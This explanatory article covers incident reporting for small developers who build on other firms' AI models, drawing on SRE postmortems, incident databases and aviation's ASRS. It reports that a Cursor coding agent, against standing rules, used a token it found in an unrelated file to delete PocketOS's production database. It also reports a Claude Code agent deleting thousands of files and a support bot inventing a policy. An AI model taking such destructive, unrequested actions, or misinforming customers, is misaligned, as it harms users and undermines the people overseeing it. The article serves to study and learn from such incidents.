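# Incident reporting for small developers who build on other companies' AI models

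## What is an AI incident when the model belongs to another company?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Incident reporting means recording these events and sharing the records with people who can learn from them or act on them, such as customers, other companies, regulators and researchers. Airlines, hospitals and software companies have reported their own failures this way for decades, but the practice is new in AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the existing definitions, databases and laws and found them inconsistent about what counts as an incident, how to classify incidents and what to report.

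Many AI products come from small companies that have never trained a model. These application builders, or builders, make products on top of AI models that other companies own. The model provider trains the model and offers it to builders, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Other firms supply tools and hosting. Upstream means closer to where the model is made, and downstream means closer to the person who uses the product. When a product causes damage, each of these companies has some of the facts, and few rules specify who must tell whom.

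The deletion of a small company's database in April 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Four companies had a part in the deletion, and two of them published conflicting accounts of it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of what happened to the company in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X dated 25 April 2026.

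On the Friday, a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands without a person typing each one, was working for PocketOS. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor from Anysphere, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

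To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that a program uses as a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one with the customers' data. The deletion took nine seconds and, as far as Crane could tell, also removed the backups.

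According to Crane, PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's standing instructions both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. Afterwards, the agent produced a text saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this text a confession, but it is doubtful evidence of what caused the deletion.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". By Saturday morning people were arriving at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept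 billing them. Crane wrote that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

The deleted data could be recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, quotes Crane's announcement on the Sunday that Cooper had "stepped in fast" and had the data back within 30 minutes. Cooper confirmed that the recovery took that long from when the two made contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates a message from Crane about the recovery to 27 April and describes the restoration as apparently complete.

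The thirty hours associated with the case are therefore how long the disruption had lasted when Crane wrote his post, and the full data came back only after that. The repair itself took half an hour. Most of the delay seems to have come from getting the right person at Railway to look, although Crane's post is hard to follow on this point because it quotes Cooper's reply and later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

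### Who controlled what

Each of the four companies had its hand on a different part of the system:

- PocketOS, the builder, set the task, wrote the project rules and kept the token in a file that the agent could read.
- Anysphere, through Cursor, supplied the agent, including its standing instructions and whatever checks stood between the model's output and a live command.
- Anthropic trained the model that produced the commands.
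- Railway stored the data, issued the token and determined what a request carrying that token could do.

PocketOS is a builder only in a loose sense. It used an AI tool to make ordinary business software, and its customers may never have dealt with a model. Anysphere fits the definition better because its product, Cursor, is built on other companies' models. One builder is therefore the customer of another, which is common enough that "the developer" of an AI system can mean any of three companies. Even a careful reader can confuse the companies involved. Leib calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor" and later describes Railway's new safeguards as ones that Cursor uses, though the two firms are separate.

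Railway published its own account on its blog on Tuesday 28 April, in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab and Crane agree on the central step, and both print the same command. Abdelwahab concedes that until that week, a deletion sent through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone, while Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse one. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

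Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: a whole account, one workspace, one project (down to a single environment), and a separate route for outside apps, which get only the permissions that a user grants them. PocketOS's token had the widest level. If that list describes the product as it was on the Friday, Crane was wrong that narrower tokens did not exist.

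Part of his complaint still holds. Workspaces, projects and environments limit where a token works, but apart from the route for outside apps, nothing on the list limits what the token can do there. PocketOS had needed a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab also acknowledges that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

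The second dispute is about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and he quoted the company's documentation, which says that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab answered that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not they have set up backups, and that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface. The recovery showed that a recent copy existed. But anyone who read that line in the documentation would have reached Crane's conclusion, and for more than a day nobody at Railway could tell him otherwise. The deletion may also have done more than make the backups "look unavailable". Abdelwahab reports that Railway fixed the problem by delaying the deletion of backups, which suggests that the agent's request had affected at least some of them.

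Cooper and Crane each explained the cause in a way that favored his own side. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token and an old endpoint (an address in the API that accepts a particular request) that lacked the usual delay. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup architecture. He didn't list any failure by PocketOS, although it had left a powerful credential within the agent's reach and apparently had no recent copy of its data anywhere else. Neither man said much about the model, though Crane promised to write separately about how much responsibility lay with the model and how much with the integration.

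Anthropic and Anysphere are best placed to explain why the agent treated deletion as a reasonable fix, but neither seems to have published an account, so the explanations have come from the customer and the host. ABC News asked both companies for comment, and Leib reports no answer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. Both articles date from within about a week of the deletion, so they could have missed a later statement. Still, the AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 1469*, contains three press articles and nothing from either company.

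Deletions of this kind have continued. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent in Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Anthropic made both the agent and the model in that case, so a user with questions had one company to contact rather than two.

### When the builder's own product does the harm

It was easy for Crane to speak up because PocketOS was a victim as well as a builder. A builder whose own product has misled or injured its customers is in a less comfortable position, as Anysphere was a year earlier.

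In April 2025, Cursor users were logged out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that users who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI system and had made up the policy. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and users reported cancelling their subscriptions.

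Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, responded on both sites. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces his statements from The Register, a technology news site. He wrote that users were free to work on several machines and that a "front-line AI support bot" had given a wrong answer. Anysphere had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labelled AI replies in email support. The logouts appear to have come from a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections.

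This public explanation was quick and fairly good, covering the error, the underlying bug, the remedy and one change of practice. In the statements that The Register quoted, however, Truell did not name the model behind the bot or say how many customers had received the false answer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* so lists an "Unknown LLM developer" alongside Anysphere (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that produces text). Another builder who runs customer support on the same model might badly want to know its name, even if an angry subscriber has little use for it.

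Anysphere was not small even then. Goldman puts its annual revenue at $100 million and reports funding talks at a valuation of nearly $10 billion. But a two-person company is in the same position when it connects another company's model to its support inbox. Anysphere chose the bot, gave it a human name and let it speak for the company, but outsiders cannot identify who made the system that generated the text.

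The same firm can thus have different roles in different incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists the firm as a developer in the PocketOS case and as a deployer, the party that puts a system to use, in the support case. Another entry describes a ransomware operator who reportedly used Cursor's agent to help break into several organizations in the spring of 2026. The people harmed in that case had no dealings with Anysphere.

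### Incident, near miss, hazard and flaw

None of this yet settles what to call these events. The most detailed set of terms comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

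- harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, to communities or to the environment.

Their notes on the definition matter more to a small builder than the list does. Financial and reputational harm to an organisation counts as harm to property, so a company's loss of its bookings qualifies even if nobody is hurt. "Use" includes misuse and uses the maker never intended, and events that arise between several interacting AI systems also count. The definition doesn't mention who owns the AI system, so the PocketOS deletion was an AI incident whether the fault lay with the model, the tool, the token or the host, and it would have been one if PocketOS had trained the model itself. Ownership does affect who knows what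 happened and who has reason to tell others.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as AI hazards, not incidents. An AI hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. It can be an event or a standing circumstance, including something in a system's design, training or operating context.

That breadth makes a fourth term, "flaw", useful. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of a system that could lead to an incident, whether or not one has occurred. In the PocketOS case, the flaws included a token with unrestricted permissions stored in a readable file, an endpoint that deleted data immediately, and an agent's tendency to act on guesses. All of them probably existed before that Friday, so someone could have reported any of them before harm occurred.

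The AI Incident Database uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. This includes near misses. The word "alleged" lowers the standard of proof, since the editors record what public documents allege and do not rule on every factual claim. The database excludes flaws that have not led to such an event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained why after a backlog of unsuitable submissions had built up in the database's review queue. They call their definition "eventy", meaning that something has to happen. They compare the excluded cases, which they call issues, to vulnerabilities in computer security, where a weakness is distinct from an actual exposure.

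A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, defines incidents more loosely. In the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident is a sudden crisis, loss or similar upset that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". So near misses count here too, if they become public.

Three versions of the PocketOS story show how the definitions differ. In the first, events happen as they did. In the second, the agent sends the same request after Railway's repair, and PocketOS reverses the deletion before it harms any customer. In the third, an agent has access to the unrestricted token, but nothing has gone wrong yet.

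| Definition | Data lost, customers stranded | Same request, reversed in time | Agent working beside the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (Perset and Aranda) | Incident | Hazard, as a near miss | Hazard |
| AI Incident Database (Atherton and McGregor) | Incident | Incident, if a public document alleges near harm | Not an incident (an "issue") |
| AIAAIC (quoted by Sidhu and colleagues) | Incident | Incident, if it becomes public | Probably not, since there is no sudden event |

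The agent behaves identically in the first two columns. The outcomes differ because of a 48-hour delay in the hosting company's software, which neither the builder nor the model provider controlled. Both columns count toward how often coding agents delete things they should leave alone, but only the first counts toward the total damage. This is a good reason for a small builder to care about near misses, since the next builder may have a host that can't undo a deletion.

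Incidents at small developers can also go uncounted because they get no publicity. A deletion that a five-person company reverses strands no customers and attracts no journalists. Under the AIAAIC wording, it counts as an incident only if someone discloses it, and the AI Incident Database, which works from public documents, would have nothing to record.

Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. One older set of labels in the AI Incident Database covers 100 cases. Harm occurred in 41, 15 were near misses, and the other 44 were unclear or unknown. The sample is small, but if public evidence often fails to show whether anyone was harmed, people outside the companies involved will find it difficult to apply a rule that counts only actual harm.

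The definition of an AI incident depends on what the reporting system is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk must have materialised as one of seven choices that a reporting system's designer must make, along with the system's policy goal, who submits and who receives the reports, and whether reporters stay anonymous. There is reason to limit reports to actual harm if the system exists to assign penalties, but to include near misses, and perhaps flaws, if it exists for learning.

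A further problem, which Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved, is how to count harm spread over many separate deployments of one model. Suppose a model tends to invent company policies and two hundred builders use it for customer support. Each builder sees one odd email and one annoyed customer. The provider may see a pattern if any of the builders report to it. Whether this is one incident or two hundred depends on the purpose of the count, but nobody can count the cases unless builders share them.

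### Four documents that people confuse

"Incident report" can mean at least four different documents, with different authors and readers.

A database record is an entry that an outside body writes, usually from press coverage. The PocketOS event has at least two, one in the AI Incident Database and one from the OECD. The OECD's record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), classes the event as an incident because the harm was "realized, not just potential." It still mentions significant data loss but not the recovery. The people who compile such records have no access to anyone's logs, so although the records make cases easier to find and compare, they repeat any errors in the first public account.

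A company sends a notice to a regulator because a law requires it, and the public may never see it. The law sets which events require a notice and the deadline for sending it. The EU AI Act, for instance, allows between two and fifteen days for "serious incidents", depending on the harm, according to Sidhu and colleagues. These legal triggers are much narrower than the general definitions above, so an event can be an AI incident under the OECD's definition even if no law requires anyone to report it.

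A public post-incident report is an account that one of the parties publishes under its own name, such as Crane's post or Abdelwahab's. Truell's messages on Reddit and Hacker News amount to a short one. The author has first-hand knowledge that no database editor has, but also has customers to keep and possibly a lawsuit to think about (Crane mentioned that he had contacted lawyers). Someone who read only Crane's post would believe that the backups were gone, while someone who read only Railway's would not learn that for more than a day the company could not tell its customer whether the backups were gone.

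An internal postmortem is a company's own account of what went wrong, why, and what will change. It is written for the engineers who have to fix the system, so it can describe weak code, bad decisions and near misses that the company would never publish. Any of the four companies in the PocketOS case may have written one. If Anysphere or Anthropic did, it probably contains the best available explanation of why the agent called `volumeDelete`, but no one has pointed to any right Crane has to read it.

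## What does a software outage postmortem contain, and where does it fall short for AI?

Internal postmortems took their present form in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large online services running. The standard guides are Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its SRE book, and a workbook chapter of the same name. They describe practices at a company with thousands of engineers, but much smaller firms have copied the format. A developer whose AI product has done something wrong would probably start from it too.

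### From trigger to publication

Teams at Google decide in advance which events call for a postmortem, so that everyone knows when to write one. The usual triggers are:

- downtime or poor service that users can see, beyond a set threshold;
- any loss of data;
- a step by the on-call engineer such as undoing a release or rerouting traffic;
- a repair that takes longer than a set time;
- a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem before any alarm did.

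Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for a postmortem. One person is responsible for the document, and the people who took part in the incident help write it.

Google's *Example Postmortem* fills in the template for an invented outage. Someone finds an unknown Shakespeare sonnet in the glove compartment of a DeLorean, and a search engine for Shakespeare's works collapses under the traffic. The parts are:

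- The impact, in numbers: 66 minutes of downtime and an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries.
- The root cause and, separately, the trigger. The cause was a bug that used up a little of the servers' capacity whenever a search term did not occur in Shakespeare. The trigger was a sudden crowd searching for a word that only the new sonnet contained.
- Detection, meaning how the team found out. Here an alarm paged the on-call engineer.
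- A timeline, almost minute by minute, which includes an engineer's arithmetic error on a whiteboard.
- Action items, each with an owner and, in most cases, a number in the bug tracker.
- Lessons, under three headings: what went well, what went wrong and "where we got lucky". A footnote explains that the last heading is really for near misses.

Google's workbook says action items must be verifiable. Its sample of a bad postmortem proposes making humans less error-prone, which nobody can check. The good sample proposes an alert that fires when more than a set share of machines goes out of service, so anyone can see whether the team has built it.

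A group of senior engineers then reviews the draft. They check that the team saved the key data, that the analysis of the cause goes deep enough and that the plan fits the problem. After that, the postmortem goes to the wider company and into a searchable archive. The workbook suggests sharing it quickly, "perhaps even" with customers. The good sample circulated within a week of the incident's end, while the bad one took four months, during which the same incident happened again.

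A two-person company can copy the template in an afternoon, but it has no group of senior engineers to review the result.

### Why the review avoids blame

Google's postmortems are blameless, which means the writers look for causes in systems and conditions and don't accuse any person or team of bad behaviour. John Allspaw, then an engineering executive at the online marketplace Etsy, made the best-known case for this rule in a 2012 essay. He later reposted it on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

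Allspaw argues that the engineer who typed the command that caused the outage knows things that no log contains, such as what they expected to happen and what they had assumed. An engineer who expects punishment will leave those details out. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and the next accident becomes more likely. Allspaw also thinks that an action must have made sense to the person at the time, or they wouldn't have taken it, so the useful question is why it made sense. He denies that this excuses the engineer, who has to give a full account and help fix the problem.

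The argument is plausible, but neither Allspaw nor Google offers much proof. Google credits postmortems with reducing its outages but gives no figures. The nearest thing to evidence is a case in the workbook, in which an engineer retried a failed job that was meant to retire one rack of machines. The list of machines left to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as no restriction. Within minutes it had erased every machine of that type worldwide. A similar incident three years later did far less damage, which Google attributes to the action items from the first postmortem. But this is only one case, and Google was able to spend several weeks on auditing afterwards.

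A blameless postmortem also depends on a shared employer who can promise not to punish anyone. The PocketOS case involved four companies, so nobody could make that promise for all of them, and the host and the customer blamed each other. A frank account can also end up in court.

### What GitLab told its users

GitLab hosts code and project records for software developers. In early 2017 its online service ran on one main database server, with a second on standby. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains how an engineer who meant to erase the data on the standby server erased the data on the main one instead.

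Heavy load that evening, partly from spam, had left the standby so far behind that it needed a fresh copy of the data. The copying tool seemed to hang because it was waiting for the main server, which is normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't make that clear. At about 23:30 an engineer decided to clear the standby's data and start again, but ran the command on the main server by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two. According to GitLab's first notice, only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB was left.

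The engineers then looked for backups and found an empty folder. The daily backup program was too old a version for the database, so it failed each time, and the receiving mail server had rejected the warning emails. GitLab had not switched on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed that the other backups were enough. Most of the data was saved only because an engineer had happened to copy it six hours earlier for an unrelated test. That copy was on cheap, slow disks, so copying it back took about 18 hours.

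GitLab's status account on Twitter first announced only "emergency database maintenance". In a later message, reproduced in InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017), the company admitted that it had "accidentally deleted production data" and linked to its engineers' live notes.

The full postmortem followed ten days after the accident. GitLab estimated that users had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 accounts. It explained why each backup method had failed or was slow. It then used a technique called the "5 Whys", in which the writer keeps asking why until there are no more answers. One chain of questions traced the erased directory back to a troll, whose abuse report had added to the load by causing GitLab's system to start deleting an employee's account. The other ended with GitLab admitting that nobody had been responsible for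 testing the backups. The postmortem then lists fifteen follow-up items, most with a number in GitLab's issue tracker. It contains small errors, such as two different end times for the lost data, and leaves out the engineer's name. The engineer had willingly included it in the live notes, but GitLab promised to redact names in future.

A status page contains far less than a postmortem. In one entry on OpenAI's page, the company reports in three short messages that it is investigating, that it has applied a fix and is watching the recovery, and that everything works again. The entry links to a separate write-up. A GitLab customer reading entries like these would have learned that the site went down and came back up, but not that GitLab had no working daily backup, which customers need to know when deciding whether to keep their own copies.

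### Ten thousand public reports

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects public accounts of software failures, from tweets and status pages to long postmortems. It opened in 2021 with 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. Courtney Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022) lists 1,856 reports from 610 organisations. Later that year, Nash's conference talk *Rethinking Reliability* (2022) gave a total of almost 10,000 reports, but from only three more organisations. Nearly all the new reports therefore seem to have come from organisations already in the database, probably through their status pages.

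InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* records that only about a quarter of the reports in the 2021 analysis named a root cause or used a formal method to find one. Nash does not regret this. She argues that a complex system fails through several conditions at once, that a "root cause" is just the point where the investigator stopped looking, and that investigators too often stop at human error. She prefers the term "contributing factors". GitLab's postmortem supports her. Its first chain of whys ends with the troll, but one of the most sensible repairs on its list, a clearer command prompt to show engineers which server they were on, had nothing to do with the troll.

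Verica also reports that root cause analysis is in decline. Its evidence is that the number of reports using root cause analysis did not keep pace as the collection grew. This evidence is weak if most of the new entries are status updates, which rarely include any analysis.

VOID's second finding concerns mean time to resolve (MTTR), the average length of an incident, which many companies track as a measure of reliability. Most incidents are short (53% in the 2021 analysis ended within two hours, as seen from outside), but a few last for days and dominate the average. If a team has nine incidents of one hour and one of 116 hours, the length of a harmless log update that Nash mentions, the mean is 12.5 hours. Halving the nine short ones would lower the mean only to about 12 hours, and one more long incident would cancel the gain.

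Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, used real incident records to test whether average incident length is a reliable measure of improvement. He split the incidents into two groups, shortened the recorded lengths in one, compared the averages and repeated this many times. Nash did the same with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the runs, the average appeared to have got worse even though the incidents had been shortened. Nash also found no real correlation between an incident's length and its severity, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. A small builder with four incidents a year has too few for their average length to show whether it is handling them faster.

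All of this describes what companies publish. Public reports are not necessarily complete or unbiased, as USENIX, an association of computing professionals, pointed out when VOID opened. Few describe near misses, for instance, because near misses rarely set off a company's formal incident process and publishing them can make the company look bad.

### How AI services fail

The best data on failures in AI services come from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for other companies. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), Chen, Yan and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of resolved AI service incidents from Microsoft's internal records, from June 2020 to February 2024, with an equal number from its other cloud services. They also classified a smaller set of severe incidents by hand.

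| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitor reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (normalised units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

This gap exists partly because the AI services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and engineers had often adapted their monitors from other kinds of service. Better monitors might therefore close some of the gap.

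But 14.5% of the severe incidents were what Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, where the service returned a bad result without any error. Most involved poor answers. In the rest, filters let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Users often found these incidents first. The causes were hard to trace because strange output can come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse.

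*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on one Microsoft platform for running models. Automatic monitors caught about 74% of them, a larger share than in the earlier Microsoft study. Around 60% of all the incidents were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and many of those failures were timeouts.

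Ranganathan and colleagues list the error code for each incident, and the codes account for at least 155 of the 156. A model that invents a refund policy normally returns a success code, so the sample contains almost no incidents of that sort and doesn't show that AI failures had become easier to detect. The 60% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because when an incident had several contributing factors, the researchers chose the one that came first in the engineers' summary.

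Outsiders have only the companies' status pages to work from. For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted up to the end of August 2024, across eight services. ChatGPT had 70 outages in 19 months, and Claude had 30 in 14 months. ChatGPT's failures took longer to fix than Claude's.

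Chu and colleagues divide a full incident report into five stages: investigating, identified, monitoring, resolved and postmortem. OpenAI added a postmortem to 29 of its 365 reports, Anthropic to 2 of 141 and Character.AI to 2 of 36, or about 6% overall. During a major ChatGPT outage in April 2024, OpenAI took almost three hours to find the problem and ten minutes to put in a fix. It published its explanation a week later.

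Disruption has probably grown since then. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes how Ookla, an internet measurement company, analyzed problems that American users reported. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Four major AI apps had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. When one of these services goes down, products built on it go down too, but everyone can see the outage.

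### When nothing is down and the answer is wrong

GitLab's accident suits the postmortem template for three reasons. Anyone who runs the old backup program against the newer database will get the same error. Users clearly lost a service. And GitLab's engineers could check the empty backup folder and the logs to find out why the folder was empty. When an AI product misbehaves, a small developer may have none of these advantages.

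An AI agent's failure may not recur when the same task is run again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and an agent's next step depends on everything it has read in the session so far. If PocketOS had rerun its task, the agent might well not have deleted the volume. This makes it hard to show that a repair has worked. If the builder changes the agent's instructions and runs the task 300 times without a deletion, the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. Google calls for action items with a verifiable result, but verifying this repair takes statistical evidence from many runs, and each run costs money.

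A second difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. Cursor's support bot told users about a login policy that didn't exist, but it answered promptly, so an uptime chart would have shown no problem. *Incident Management* sets out the current rules at Railway, PocketOS's host. Railway counts an hour of major outage as an hour of downtime, an hour of partial outage as 18 minutes, and an hour of slow or error-prone service as none. It promises a thorough report for every major outage. Its list of reports has no entry between 30 March and 19 May 2026, so it doesn't include the PocketOS deletion, though Railway did write about that on its blog. Railway's storage was up at the time and had carried out a valid request. The list does include an episode in which Railway cached the data of logged-in users, so the company evidently reports some failures that are not outages.

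A builder can read its own prompts and logs, but it can't open the model that failed or see what the provider has changed. More generally, Sidhu and colleagues point out that signals of an AI incident are spread over cloud providers, downstream developers and other firms, so no single company sees them all. Allspaw's method is especially hard to apply to an AI agent because it relies on asking the person who acted what they expected and assumed. An agent will answer the same questions fluently, as PocketOS's did, but nobody should treat its answers as an engineer's testimony.

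Reliability engineers can fairly reply that complex outages were never as tidy as the template suggests. GitLab's combination of spam, a troll, a silent tool and backups in poor condition will never recur in that form. Nash says the same of complex failures in general, and concludes that a company should study its weak points instead of preparing for a repeat. A postmortem also doesn't require downtime. Google's triggers for writing one include any data loss, which covers PocketOS, and any problem that a person found before the monitors did, which covers the support bot. Google wrote a postmortem when its software erased those machines around the world, even though very few users noticed.

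Companies also write postmortems about failures in parts they can't inspect. Railway's list includes a suspension of its Google Cloud account and an outage at Cloudflare, a network company, and its stated policy is that "upstream failures are our failures". PocketOS could have listed the agent's guess as a contributing factor, without explaining why it guessed, alongside the over-powerful token, the instant deletion and the lack of a recent backup elsewhere. It could have fixed the token and the backup without knowing anything about the model. Microsoft's engineers often work this way too. In the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, only 7.6% of the remedies were code changes, and some were advice to a customer to reword a prompt or switch to a more stable model.

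This reply resolves most of the problems with repetition and harm, but it is less convincing about access. After an ordinary cloud outage, the supplier can usually find the fault and say when it is fixed. A model provider can also publish a postmortem, but it may not know why its model guessed, and the model may still tend to guess for every other developer who builds on it. The postmortem can then honestly record that the agent guessed, but include no action item for the model itself.

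A postmortem of an AI failure is of little use to other developers unless it has enough detail for them to check for the same problem. GitLab published the version numbers of its database and backup program, so readers with the same combination could check their own backups. For an AI product, the equivalent would be the exact model, its instructions, the tools it could use and how often the behaviour recurred in repeated runs. Google's postmortem template has no section for any of these.

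## Why do pilots report their own mistakes?

Since 1976, American aviation has had a limited form of blameless reporting that covers the whole industry. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects accounts of errors and hazards, removes the names, and publishes some of the accounts. A pilot who reports breaking a rule by accident can often avoid a penalty.

The system grew out of a crash described in Hooey (2021), *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the crew and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same thing in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass the warning on to TWA.

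### Ten days to file

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for ASRS but asked NASA to run it. NASA does aviation research and has no power to fine or ground anyone. The FAA's reason, quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, was that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the system.

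The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers or "any other person" may report, and they may describe a hazard even if nothing has happened yet. The FAA promises not to ask NASA who filed a report and not to use the report in any enforcement action. It may still learn of a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller. In that case it can formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate (the licence to fly) if:

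- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot therefore has a good reason to fill in the form after straying into restricted airspace without knowing whether anyone noticed. The form takes about half an hour. The FAA acknowledges that some people file to reduce their own culpability, though it thinks this is becoming the exception.

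The waiver binds only the FAA, so it doesn't protect a pilot from an employer or a passenger who sues. The system doesn't cover crimes or accidents. If someone reports one anyway, NASA sends the report, with the name still attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department for a crime or accident investigators for an accident.

### What NASA does with a report

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They combine reports about the same event, choose some for fuller study and sometimes telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. They also code details such as the phase of flight and the contributing factors in standard terms. NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter, sends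 back the strip with a time stamp and destroys the original report. The strip proves that the reporter met the deadline, and NASA keeps no copy of it. The FAA's circular reports no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 records about drones, includes one from a pilot whose search and rescue team had demonstrated a cargo drone at a conference. After returning home, the pilot reread the team's authorisation and found that it covered flights only in their own county. The flight had gone well and the report mentions no complaint, but the pilot filed it anyway and wrote, "I feel awful for it". The public record replaces the airport's name with "ZZZ" but gives the month, a six-hour block of the day and the exact model of drone.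 Someone who attended the conference could probably still work out which team it was.

When a report describes a hazard that somebody could fix, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible, but it can't order a repair. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a piece of pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern, and arranged a correction.

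By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK* (2026). It now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though in February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

### Accident investigators and employers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and operators must report accidents to it whether or not anyone files with NASA. Its investigations are much more thorough than an ASRS report, but they usually begin after the damage is done. NTSB investigators uncovered United's near miss at Dulles only because they were investigating the TWA crash. ASRS exists to catch such warnings earlier. This division of work also makes the FAA's leniency easier to defend, since the FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations that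 did not end in an accident.

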